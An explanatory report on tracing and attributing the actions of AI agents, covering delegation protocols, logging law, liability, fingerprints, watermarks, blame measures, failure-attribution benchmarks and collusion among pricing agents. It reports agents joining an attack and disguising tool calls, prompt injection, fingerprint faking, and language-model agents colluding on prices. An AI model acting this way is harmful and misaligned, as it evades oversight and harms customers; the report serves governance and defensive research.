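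A Poppy session starts on the company's website, where the agent learns how to connect. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* explains that the agent can first act as a guest, for example to check whether a product is in stock. If the agent needs account access, the customer signs in and chooses between read-only and write access. The whole visit counts as one OAuth session, even if it moves from a web page to the company's own agent.

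Two levels of access are not enough for Dana. An agent that can book a room for €200 could also book one for €900, unless the hotel sets its own limit. The partners plan to add finer permissions later, and products built on Poppy already offer some. Descope's Envoy, for example, lets a shop allow an agent to place orders but not change the payment method.

The company Proof takes a stricter approach with x401, which it put into production in October 2026. According to its press release, published by PYMNTS as *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, the customer approves the exact terms of a transaction in an identity wallet on a personal device, and the wallet signs them. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer matches. The business learns who the customer is and what they approved. These are the vendor's own claims, and the system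 is very new.

| Scheme | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which web address published the signing key | Who the user is and what they allowed | Working-group draft of September 2026, expires 5 March 2027 |
| AWS workload identities | Which workload acted under a shared role | Who asked for the work | Preview, late 2026 |
| Poppy | Which agent is acting for which customer, with read or write access | Whether the customer wanted this particular action | Draft 0.1, 9 October 2026 |
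| x401 | Which person's wallet signed which terms | Whether the person understood them | In production since October 2026 |

These schemes complement one another. In Dana's booking, a workload identity could identify the instance to company B, Web Bot Auth could identify B to the hotel, and a delegation scheme could connect the request to Dana. Nobody has yet shown that they work together across many companies.

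### Directories and official standards

A hotel that meets an unfamiliar agent also needs somewhere to look it up. The Agent Name Service, proposed in 2025, would work much like the internet's domain name system. An agent registers a name with its address and a certificate, and other agents look up the name to find the agent's address and certificate. A lookup shows only what someone registered, so its value for attribution depends on how carefully the registry checks applicants. Although Indicio sells an alternative, it makes a good objection to central lists in general. The company that runs one can see every transaction and charge for each check, and agents can go offline if its system fails.

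China has announced its first national standard for connecting AI agents, "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection". Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which relies on the *South China Morning Post*, mentions seven sub-standards and a unified identity framework for all AI agents. An agent ID is useless to a service that doesn't recognise it, and a single national framework could avoid this problem within China. A foreign service, such as a hotel in Lisbon, would benefit only if it accepted Chinese IDs too.

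The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper discusses how existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, could be applied to agents, how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way, and how those actions could be traced back to a person's approval. The NCCoE sensibly planned to start with agents inside companies, but this postpones work on untrusted outside agents, whose actions are the hardest to attribute.

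The centre received around 650 responses and has since decided to look at consumer agents too, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Most of the experts who responded seem to favour adapting existing standards over inventing new ones. In a post based on the comments, NIST warned that many insecure practices with agents are the same ones that have caused problems in identity systems for decades. In mid-November 2026 the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses instead of AI.) The planned result is a practical guide for organisations, which would not oblige anyone to identify their agents.

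### Who has to keep records?

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

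These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Six months should be long enough for many investigations, including one like that into the Hugging Face intrusion. The duty's scope is a bigger limitation, since Dana's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even where the duty applies, Article 12 doesn't require companies to use a common identifier for a task that passes between them, so their logs can still be hard to join.

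Anita Srinivasan, writing on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, proposes a duty to record, at every handoff between agents, which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even a perfect log can't show who acted if the agents in it are unknown. OpenTelemetry, a software-monitoring project, has already done some of the technical work by publishing common conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls.

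Her proposal records the developer but should also record the operator. If company B runs its program on a model from another company and configures it badly, the developer's name would lead investigators to the wrong company. A log of every handoff would also contain a lot of private information, so the law would have to specify who may read it.

### Who answers when the chain is missing?

Suppose B's program books Dana's room from 2 to 14 May instead of 2 to 4 May, so she owes €2,400 instead of €400. Company A says its assistant passed on the right dates, and B says its program booked the dates it received. If nobody recorded the handoff, Dana can't show which of them is right.

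California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This helps when only one company is involved, but Srinivasan points out that the law doesn't settle which company is responsible when the agents of several companies interact.

Older legal doctrines are also hard to apply here. Product liability law distinguishes the maker of a component from the company that assembles the product, but in this case an agent chose the "components" while it was running. An employer is liable for what an employee does on its behalf, but neither Dana nor anyone at company A decided to use B's program. Courts can divide damages among wrongdoers according to fault, but they need evidence of what each one contributed.

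Srinivasan calls missing traceability the crux of the problem. She is right if the court must divide the loss according to fault, but two of the rules she suggests would need much less tracing. Under joint and several liability, Dana could recover the full €2,000 from either company once she had shown that they were jointly responsible, and the companies would then have to settle the shares between themselves. Under the other rule, the court would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent, here the assistant, is responsible unless the developer proves otherwise.

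As in Li and Schnedler's model of teams, making one party responsible in advance works only if that party can influence the others. Company A can, because it decides which outside agents its assistant may use. If it had to pay whenever it couldn't prove that someone else made the mistake, it would have good reason to reject agents that don't sign their handoffs. This may produce good records sooner than a law specifying what to log, although small companies might struggle to bear the risk. It would often be fairer to presume company A responsible than a separate developer, since company A chose how to deploy the assistant.

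Contracts already settle who is responsible in some cases. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised agents. Biometric Update reports that Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible for overseeing them. Under Delta's rule, nobody has to trace an action beyond the account, but Sarah would have to pay for whatever her husband or a hacker told the assistant to do.

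### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature identifies the key used, but the key's owner can always claim that a thief used it. Suppose signed logs let the ten operators catch all overdrawing, while thieves misuse each honest agent's key in 2% of rounds. If the operators always hold the key's owner responsible, permanent exclusion deters overdrawing when the discount factor δ is at least 0.51.

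Suppose they can't tell real thefts from invented ones and accept half of all theft excuses. They then punish only half of deliberate overdrawing, and δ must be at least 0.68. This leniency doesn't help honest agents on average. They earn 2.96 a round under either rule, because punishments that come half as often must be twice as severe to deter. Holding owners responsible for their keys is therefore the better rule unless there is some way to check the excuse, and it also gives owners a reason to protect their keys.

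Revocation limits the damage from a theft. AIP (2026), an individual draft published on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, specifies that revoking a compromised agent also revokes the agents it created, within a set time. The draft states that this does not prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. If a web page tricks B's program into booking twelve nights, nothing has been stolen, and the request passes every check because the program signs it with its own key and a valid token.

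The same is true if B's program misreads the dates. Dana's token set a price per night but no number of nights, so it permitted the booking even though she never wanted it. Biometric Update reports a related point from Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification: a service that receives only a passkey or other credential can't tell whether a person or the agent approved the action.

Signing exact terms, as in x401, comes closer to proving intent. Dana would see "12 nights, €2,400" on her phone before she approved anything. But people can review only so many requests. Indicio's presentation cited a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks that found about 71 agents for each employee. If each agent asked for one approval an hour, the employee would get more than one request a minute. People would soon approve them without reading them. Exact approval is best kept for large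 or irreversible actions, with broad limits for the rest.

Signed handoffs can provide some evidence of what caused a mistake. If A's assistant signed a message with the dates 2 to 4 May, and B's program signed a booking for 2 to 14 May, the mistake happened on B's side. But if the assistant had written only "a short stay from 2 May", the signatures would prove who sent those words and who chose twelve nights, but not whether B's program would have chosen correctly if the message had been clearer.

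## Can an unsigned action or a joint failure be traced afterwards?

Investigators can often work out which model took an unsigned action, because models differ in how they write and act. Identifying the instance or its operator this way is much harder. When several agents contributed to a failure, someone still has to decide whose action caused it, even if the logs show exactly what each agent did.

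### Recognising a model by its behaviour

A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern that a model tends to leave in its actions. Willison relied on an informal one when he guessed from an account's behaviour that it ran on OpenClaw. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) automates this for web-browsing agents. The researchers added a script to web pages to record what agents did there, then used a classifier to tell 14 models apart from the recordings. The best macro F1 score was 96%. This score is averaged across the models and falls when the classifier fails to recognise a model's actions or attributes another model's actions to it.

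A website can also set traps for attacking agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes some that get the agent to state which model it runs on. Since an agent can lie, other traps make it write free text. The investigator builds a profile from the short sequences of characters or words in that text and picks the known model whose average profile is closest. Similar traps can identify the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

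Even a model with no profile on file will have a closest match, so this method will identify the wrong model unless the investigator rejects poor matches. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, so Hugging Face could not have had a profile of it. A resemblance to OpenAI's public models might have been a useful lead, but not proof.

A provider can also fake a fingerprint. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, a method for tuning a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. The paper also warns that evidence for a broad claim, such as the model family, doesn't prove a narrower one, such as the exact version.

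Even a fingerprint that identifies the right model every time may not be enough to show whom to punish. If six of the ten agents on a shared service use the same model, identifying that model still leaves six operators as suspects.

### Watermarks in choices and text

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an agent's developer or operator adds and that someone with the right key can detect. Text watermarks usually work by making the model slightly favour certain words. *TRACE* (2026) explains that this fails for most actions because most of the words that would carry the mark disappear when an agent turns its decision into a structured tool call.

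Researchers have therefore started to hide watermarks in the agent's choices. Suppose an agent is equally likely to check a calendar or an inbox first. Normally it would pick at random, but a watermarked agent picks using a number calculated from a secret key. The choice still looks random to anyone without the key. An investigator with the key can recalculate the number and check whether the choice matches. An unmarked agent would match one such choice half the time, but it would match 30 in a row only about once in a billion sessions.

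*AgentMark* (2026) encodes a whole identifier in an agent's choices, and an investigator can recover it even if some steps are missing or the log ends early. The paper also tested the method together with a text watermark, SynthID-Text. It decoded the identifier correctly every time and, on one benchmark, detected the text watermark in 96.6% of cases.

Watermarks of this kind work only when the agent has a choice of actions. *TRACE* points out that often only one tool makes sense, and that a watermark that pushes the agent towards another makes it worse at its job. Recovery of the watermark may also fail when the agent's instructions or surroundings change while it runs, which *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) describes as an open question.

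The bigger limitation is that the operator has to cooperate. In the scheme from *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the operator logs how likely the agent was to take each available action. The investigator needs this log and the secret key to check a session. An operator who plans to overdraw can leave out the watermark or withhold the log. Because the investigator holds the same key as the agent, a dishonest investigator could also fake a marked session and frame the operator. A digital signature avoids this risk of forgery because the checker needs only the public key.

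Watermarks can also show which agent wrote which part of a report after the logs are gone. Each agent watermarks its text with its own key, and the auditor tests which key best fits each passage. Without watermarks, this is very hard to do. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), ChatGPT assigned 31–32% of the text to the right agent when there were four agents and 19–21% when there were six. Guessing would get about 25% and 17% if the agents had written equal amounts.

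Knowing who wrote a false sentence doesn't settle who was at fault, since the writer may have copied it faithfully from another agent.

### Who caused the overload?

Suppose agents A, B and C draw 5, 4 and 3 units from a shared service in one round, for a total of 12. The service fails if the total exceeds its limit.

Under the "but for" test, a basic test of causation in law, an agent's action is a cause of the failure if the failure would not have happened without it. If the limit is 10, each agent is a but-for cause, because any two of them draw 9 units or fewer. If the limit is 8, A and B are but-for causes but C is not, because A and B draw 9 without it. If the limit is 6, any two agents are enough to overload the service, so no agent is a but-for cause, though it would be strange to conclude that nobody was responsible.

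Theories of actual causality avoid this conclusion by looking for a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the failure. With a limit of 6, any two of the three draws form such a set, so each agent is part of a cause. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility based on this idea. In simple cases like this one, it is 1 divided by the number of actions that would have to change, including the agent's own.

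The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the failure into shares that add up to one. If the agents start drawing one after another, the blame goes to the agent whose draw first pushes the total over the limit. An agent's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the blame. With a limit of 8, the order A, C, B gives totals of 5, 8 and 12, so B gets the blame. B gets the blame in three of the six orders, A in the other three, and C in none.

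| Limit | Compared with | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility (A, B, C) | Shapley shares (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Drawing nothing | A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 8 | Drawing nothing | A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 6 | Drawing nothing | None | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 10 | Drawing at most a fair share | None | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The first three rows compare each agent's actual draw with drawing nothing. When the limit is 10, C gets as much blame as A, even though C drew less than its fair share of 3.33 units.

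In the last row, blame depends instead on what would have happened if an agent had drawn no more than its fair share of 3.33. C drew only 3, so it gets no blame. Cutting only A's draw to 3.33 would leave a total of 10.33, and cutting only B's would leave 11.33. Both would have to cut back to prevent the failure, so neither is a but-for cause alone and each gets half the blame.

A and B have equal shares because the calculation depends only on whether the service failed. If the harm is instead the size of the overload, 2 units, the same method attributes 1.5 units to A and 0.5 to B. This may be fairer if the damage grows with the overload, but not if any excess crashes the service.

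Choosing a baseline is therefore a normative decision about what each agent was entitled to do, and it cannot be derived from a log or formula. The group might choose equal shares, or it might give more to an agent that paid more or had an urgent task. Operators choose a baseline when they agree on quotas, which is a good reason to agree on them before anything goes wrong.

### When agents react to one another

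The three agents drew at the same time, but causes are harder to identify when one agent's action affects what another does later. Suppose an agent deletes a file on Monday but would otherwise have deleted it on Tuesday. The file would have been lost anyway, so Monday's deletion fails the but-for test.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl let the investigator hold other actions fixed as they actually happened. The agent deleted nothing on Tuesday, and if that is held fixed, the file would have survived without Monday's deletion. Monday's deletion is therefore a cause.

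This rule can give the wrong answer when agents watch each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine, the victim would have lived, so the Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

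Their own definition counts an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that point in the alternative history. It also requires the set of changes to be as small as possible. Changing the assassin's action is enough, so the bodyguard's choice is not part of the cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating a card game in which the agents could take 12 actions in total. In most games, the Halpern–Pearl definition included at least two actions that broke the rule about information. Correcting this and the other problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on how responsibility was calculated.

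Triantafyllou and colleagues also point out a loophole in Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives a more persistent agent less blame. An agent that deletes a file on Monday has a degree of responsibility of 1 if it would otherwise have left the file alone on Tuesday, but only 1/2 if it would have tried again. They close the loophole by not counting the additional changes that the agent itself would have to make.

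These methods all require a model of what the agents would have done otherwise. When agents act partly at random, several causal models may fit the observed behaviour equally well but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. An investigator can sometimes run the agents again instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that replaces one step with a new sample from the same agent, continues the run, and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. The researchers validated it on artificial cases with known causes. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that had emailed real people, because the investigator couldn't rerun their replies.

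An early action may also cause harm through several other agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) isolates the part of an action's effect that passes through later agents' choices, then uses the Shapley value to divide that part among those agents. This could help if a planner gave a bad instruction that three other agents should have questioned.

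### Fairness rules that conflict

Sometimes a group wants to divide blame for poor results over many rounds, and not for one failure. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define the loss as the gap between the best average result the agents could have achieved together and the result they did achieve. They consider several properties that a way of dividing this loss should have, including these four:

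- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole loss.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent that never makes any difference gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent doesn't get more blame for switching to behaviour that improves the group's result, given what the others do.

There is a proof that no method has all four properties. The Shapley value has the first three but can reward an agent for making things worse.

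For example, suppose two agents exchange data, and each can use an old or a new format. The group earns 10 if both use the new one. If agent 2 uses the old format, the group earns 2 whatever agent 1 does. If agent 2 uses the new format while agent 1 uses the old one, the group earns nothing. Agent 1 always uses the old format, so agent 2 helps the group most by using it too. The table shows how much blame agent 2 gets for each choice.

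| Method | Agent 2 uses the old format (group loses 8) | Agent 2 uses the new format (group loses 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 2 |
| Average participation | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Under the Shapley value, agent 2 can cut its blame from 4 to 1 by switching to the new format, even though the group then loses the 2 it was earning. This is because agent 2 gets credit for what the pair could have earned if agent 1 had switched too.

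Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame only for the loss it could have prevented by changing its own action. This gives agent 2 the right incentive, but when both agents use the old format, neither can reduce the loss of 8 alone, so neither gets any blame. The method can also assign too much blame. If any one of four agents could have prevented the whole loss, each gets blamed for all of it.

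Triantafyllou and colleagues designed average participation as a compromise. For every possible group of agents, it calculates how much that group could have improved the result and divides this equally among the members that can make a difference. It then averages over the groups. Agent 2 again has a reason to keep the old format, but the two agents together get only 2.7 of the 8 units of blame. The method satisfies only a weaker version of performance monotonicity, which doesn't cover changes in who can make a difference.

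For deterrence, performance monotonicity seems more important than efficiency. The operators of a shared service can set fines at whatever level deters, so the shares needn't add up to the loss. But they should not use a rule that rewards an agent for making things worse. Efficiency matters more if the aim is to compensate a victim, who would otherwise bear any unassigned part of the loss.

All three methods require knowledge of how the agents behave, which an investigator usually has to estimate from a limited number of logs. In simulations, treating the best estimate as the truth typically led to too much blame for an agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a property called Blackstone consistency, which means that an agent should never get more blame just because the investigator is unsure how the agents behave. It is named after the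 jurist who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

They do this by considering every plausible description of the agents' behaviour and giving each agent the lowest blame that any description supports. But the total blame then shrinks as uncertainty grows. For marginal contribution, it dropped to zero even at fairly low uncertainty. In terms of the ten-agent example, this method lowers f, the chance of punishing an honest agent, but also q, the chance of punishing one that overdraws.

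### Finding the mistake in a log

Researchers have also tried giving the whole log to a language model and asking which agent caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, a set of logs from failed runs by teams of agents. Each log is labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would have led to success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

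*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical case. A team of agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. One step correctly produced Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The investigator has to identify the agent that misread the result, not one that repeated the mistake.

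Who&When has 126 runs by automatically generated teams, averaging 9 steps per run, and 58 runs by hand-designed teams, averaging 29. The table shows how often different methods found the right agent and step.

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt, 2025 | 51–54% | 13–14% | 53–55% | 4–5% |
| Whole log in one prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 46% | 50% | 22% |
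| Adaptive Influence Graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |
| BLADE | 67% | 54% | 59% | 31% |

The three methods in the original 2025 paper were very poor at identifying which step caused a failure. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always blaming the last step would be right in 12% of the long runs, more than any of the three methods achieved. Always blaming the first step would be right in 16% of the short runs.

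*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the Opus 5 results. In its method, one agent turns the log into a graph of who used whose work. Another starts from a suspicious step and follows the graph backwards, checking the original log before it moves the blame to an earlier step. The way the log is presented matters a lot for some models. Just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at identifying the decisive step from 21% to 48% in the short runs, but raised Opus 5's by only about 2 points.

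BLADE estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used that information correctly, misread it, or repeated or repaired an existing error. A model then makes the final judgment from these findings and the whole log. Running BLADE on 1,228 failures cost about $1.90 in total. The investigation of OpenAI's agents used $400,000 of computing, although its transcripts were much longer.

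The rankings of the newest methods are not reliable. Of the 58 long runs, BLADE finds the decisive step in one more than the graph method does. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports beating the previous best in these runs by 3.45 percentage points, which is two runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of long runs with ordinary prompting, far above the 50% in the table. But the paper's percentages suggest that Opus 5 was tested on only 28 of these runs.

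Zheng and colleagues also found that small models encode information that is missing from their answers. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of seven open models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a probe found the decisive step in 48% of short runs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14%. Some of this gain may come from training the probes on labelled failures, since the prompted models had no such training.

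Specialised training has also worked well in other studies. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that a small model trained on sequences of steps beat language-model judges on Who&When. The model trained in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found the right agent in 81% of cases and the right step in 63% on a different dataset, TracerTraj. It is unclear how well such models would do on failures unlike those they were trained on.

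### Is there always a right answer?

People often disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had led to failure. Of the steps marked by at least one annotator, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. Another benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), still scores each prediction against a single agent and step. It also reports how often predictions fall within a set distance of the labelled step.

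*DoVer* (2025) found similar uncertainty in Who&When's labels. In some runs, for example, the agents try several strategies, and a reasonable person could blame a step in any of them. A method may therefore be right when it disagrees with a label, and to score 100% it would have to learn the annotators' habits as well as the causes of failure.

Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, avoids much of this problem. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators took successful runs, inserted an error, and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. On the part of the dataset that uses an agent team called Magentic-One, BLADE identified the agent at fault in 84% of cases and the faulty step in 81%.

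However, inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and some of the data revealed which step had been altered. Guo and colleagues noticed that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, only the altered step's text differed from a progress record stored in the same file. They removed this record before testing, but scores from tests that left it in could be far too high.

The definition of a decisive step has the same gap as the but-for test. If two agents independently make mistakes and either mistake alone would ruin the result, correcting one is not enough, so neither step is decisive. When several steps do qualify, choosing the earliest blames the agent that introduced an error and not the reviewer that should have caught it. This convention is useful for debugging, but if the reviewer was there to catch such errors, it would probably be fair to assign it some of the blame.

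### Can cooperation tolerate these error rates?

Suppose the ten operators use an investigator that names the right agent 71% of the time, matching the best result on short runs. In 20% of rounds, another agent causes a failure. In the worst case, all the false accusations fall on the same honest agent, which is then wrongly accused in 5.8% of rounds (0.2 × 0.29), so f = 0.058. If that agent overdraws and causes a failure, the investigator names it with probability q = 0.71.

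With permanent exclusion after one accusation, the earlier condition δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f) gives a threshold of about 0.63. Exclusion is therefore enough to deter, but an honest agent can expect to lose its access after about 17 rounds. Under the milder punishment described earlier, which is just severe enough to deter, it would earn an average of 2.82 a round out of a possible 3.

The operators could also wait for more accusations before excluding an agent. If they require the investigator to name it in at least four of ten rounds, they will wrongly exclude this honest agent in fewer than one review in 500, and miss an agent that overdraws every round in fewer than one in 100. These rates assume that the investigator's mistakes are independent. A language model that once blames an agent for a message it only passed on may repeat that mistake every time, and ten accusations would then be hardly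 better evidence than one.

An investigation can also identify the right agent but the wrong step. On the long runs, the graph method named the right agent 64% of the time but found the right step only 29% of the time. It therefore got the step wrong in more than half of the cases where it named the right agent. An operator could easily rebut such an accusation, even though its agent was at fault. Operators should treat the investigator's answer as a lead and check the step before they impose a serious penalty.

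A more serious problem is that the agents in these benchmarks were not trying to hide anything. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their tool calls, and a cheat that can alter the log or frame another agent will be harder to catch. If the investigator named such a cheat only 10% of the time, and still wrongly accused it in 5.8% of its honest rounds, q would be less than 2f and permanent exclusion would not deter it at any discount factor. Signed logs that the agent can't write itself would do more to prevent this than a few extra points of accuracy on Who&When.

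## When does better attribution do harm?

The payoffs in the ten-agent example could also describe a cartel. Suppose the agents set prices for ten rival sellers. Each seller earns 3 a round if they all keep prices high and 1 if they all compete, while a seller that undercuts the rest earns 5. If the sellers can see which one cut its price, they can punish that seller, and the threat keeps prices high. The theory is the same as before, but now customers pay more because the sellers cooperate.

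*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses "collusion" to mean any unwanted cooperation between AI agents. That definition would include the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined.

### Publishing the price of concrete

In the early 1990s, Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete had public list prices but gave individual customers large secret discounts. The competition authority thought buyers would get better deals if they knew what others paid. In October 1993, it decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and publish each plant's prices about once a quarter.

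*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that the average prices of the two grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was only 1–2%. The authority released its first figures on 8 April 1994. Around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly the whole market, prices rose by 20–25% between April and July. The Aarhus plants' prices varied by up to 30% around their average early on but ended up within about 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

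Before the authority published its figures, a firm that lost an order could not be sure which rival had undercut it, or whether any had. In Green and Porter's model, this kind of uncertainty leads to price wars. The published figures showed which firms had been giving discounts, so sellers could monitor each other reliably. The industry would have struggled to produce such figures itself, because a firm that gives secret discounts also has reason to lie about them.

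Albaek and colleagues considered whether higher demand or costs could explain the price increase. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994. But production stayed below its 1991 level, and the industry had plenty of spare capacity. Even in 1987, when production was more than 50% higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity and delivery fleets about 62%. Costs don't explain the increase either, since wages and energy prices hardly changed and cement became cheaper.

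The study has no data from regions where prices weren't published, and the authority refused access to its earlier price data. The study therefore cannot rule out that prices in January 1994 were unusually low and that part of the increase was a recovery. The differences between regions do support the collusion explanation. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were probably too far apart to compete much. The authority stopped publishing prices in December 1996.

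The figures were usually about three months old when they appeared, but sellers still seem to have found them useful. The earlier formula for delayed identification, δᴰ ≥ 1/2, predicts this. With the ten-agent payoffs, a firm that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's would keep its prices high even if its rivals took six years to identify a price cutter. Delaying publication therefore does little to stop patient sellers from keeping prices high.

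Publication doesn't always harm buyers. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) explain in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* that economists disagree about its likely effects. One argument for it is that better-informed firms plan better, which can benefit their customers too. The risk seems greatest when a market has few sellers and the figures identify each of them. Buyers could still use an average over many sellers to check whether they were overpaying, without the figures revealing which seller gave a discount.

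### What pricing agents see of each other

Language-model agents can keep prices high without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran 42 simulated markets in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate and were instructed to maximise long-run profit. Prices ended up above the competitive level, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. A later test with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

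The prospect of retaliation was partly why prices were high. When the researchers reset a run and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged substantially more. But every agent saw every price, so the main experiment can't show how much that visibility mattered.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied what agents could see. They paired agents based on a version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each pairing ten times. They also varied the agents' patience by giving an agent a discount factor δ of either 0.95 or 0 in its prompt.

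| Pair of agents | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient, both see the other's past prices | 22% |
| Both patient, only one sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| One patient and one impatient, both see past prices | 10% |
| Both impatient, both see past prices | About 0% |

This tests patience more directly than most of the experiments with AI agents described earlier, and the agents behaved as the theory predicts. The result for visibility also fits the theory. In Keppo and colleagues' model, a seller's willingness to collude depends on the probability q that its rival detects a price cut. With the ten-agent payoffs, their condition for collusion becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q), which is the same as the condition for restraint on the shared service. Any improvement in monitoring that makes restraint on the shared service easier to sustain would help a cartel just as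 much.

In a typical run with unequal information, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own at about $1.60. The other agent saw this and settled at $1.55, close to the competitive price of $1.47. The main experiments include no pair in which neither agent could see the other's prices, so it is unclear how much of this came from poor monitoring and how much from the mismatch between the two agents. Even an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices could see its own sales, which fall when a rival undercuts it.

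Hiding prices may also weaken collusion without ending it. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, unequal information reduced the markup from 57% to just over 40%. Adding sellers had a larger effect on the DeepSeek agents. When patient sellers could all see one another's prices, increasing their number from three to five reduced the markup over the competitive level from 36% to 3%.

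Secrecy is also of little use if the agents can talk to each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes an Andon Labs report on a simulated business run by Claude Opus 4.6. The agent proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that its coordination had worked.

### Records for an overseer only

An overseer can keep detailed records that the agents never see. Like the random audits described earlier, secret logs can still deter overdrawing if the provider can suspend accounts itself. If the ten operators were competing travel sites, for example, secrecy would make sense, because each could otherwise see from the logs how much business its rivals were doing.

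An overseer can also act against collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated markets in which two language-model firms decided how much of several goods to produce and could collude by dividing the goods between them. In one condition, a software overseer checked public market results for signs of collusion and imposed sanctions from a published list. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

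In that study, telling the agents not to collude without enforcing it made no reliable difference. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to such an instruction, but noted that firms may have little reason to give it.

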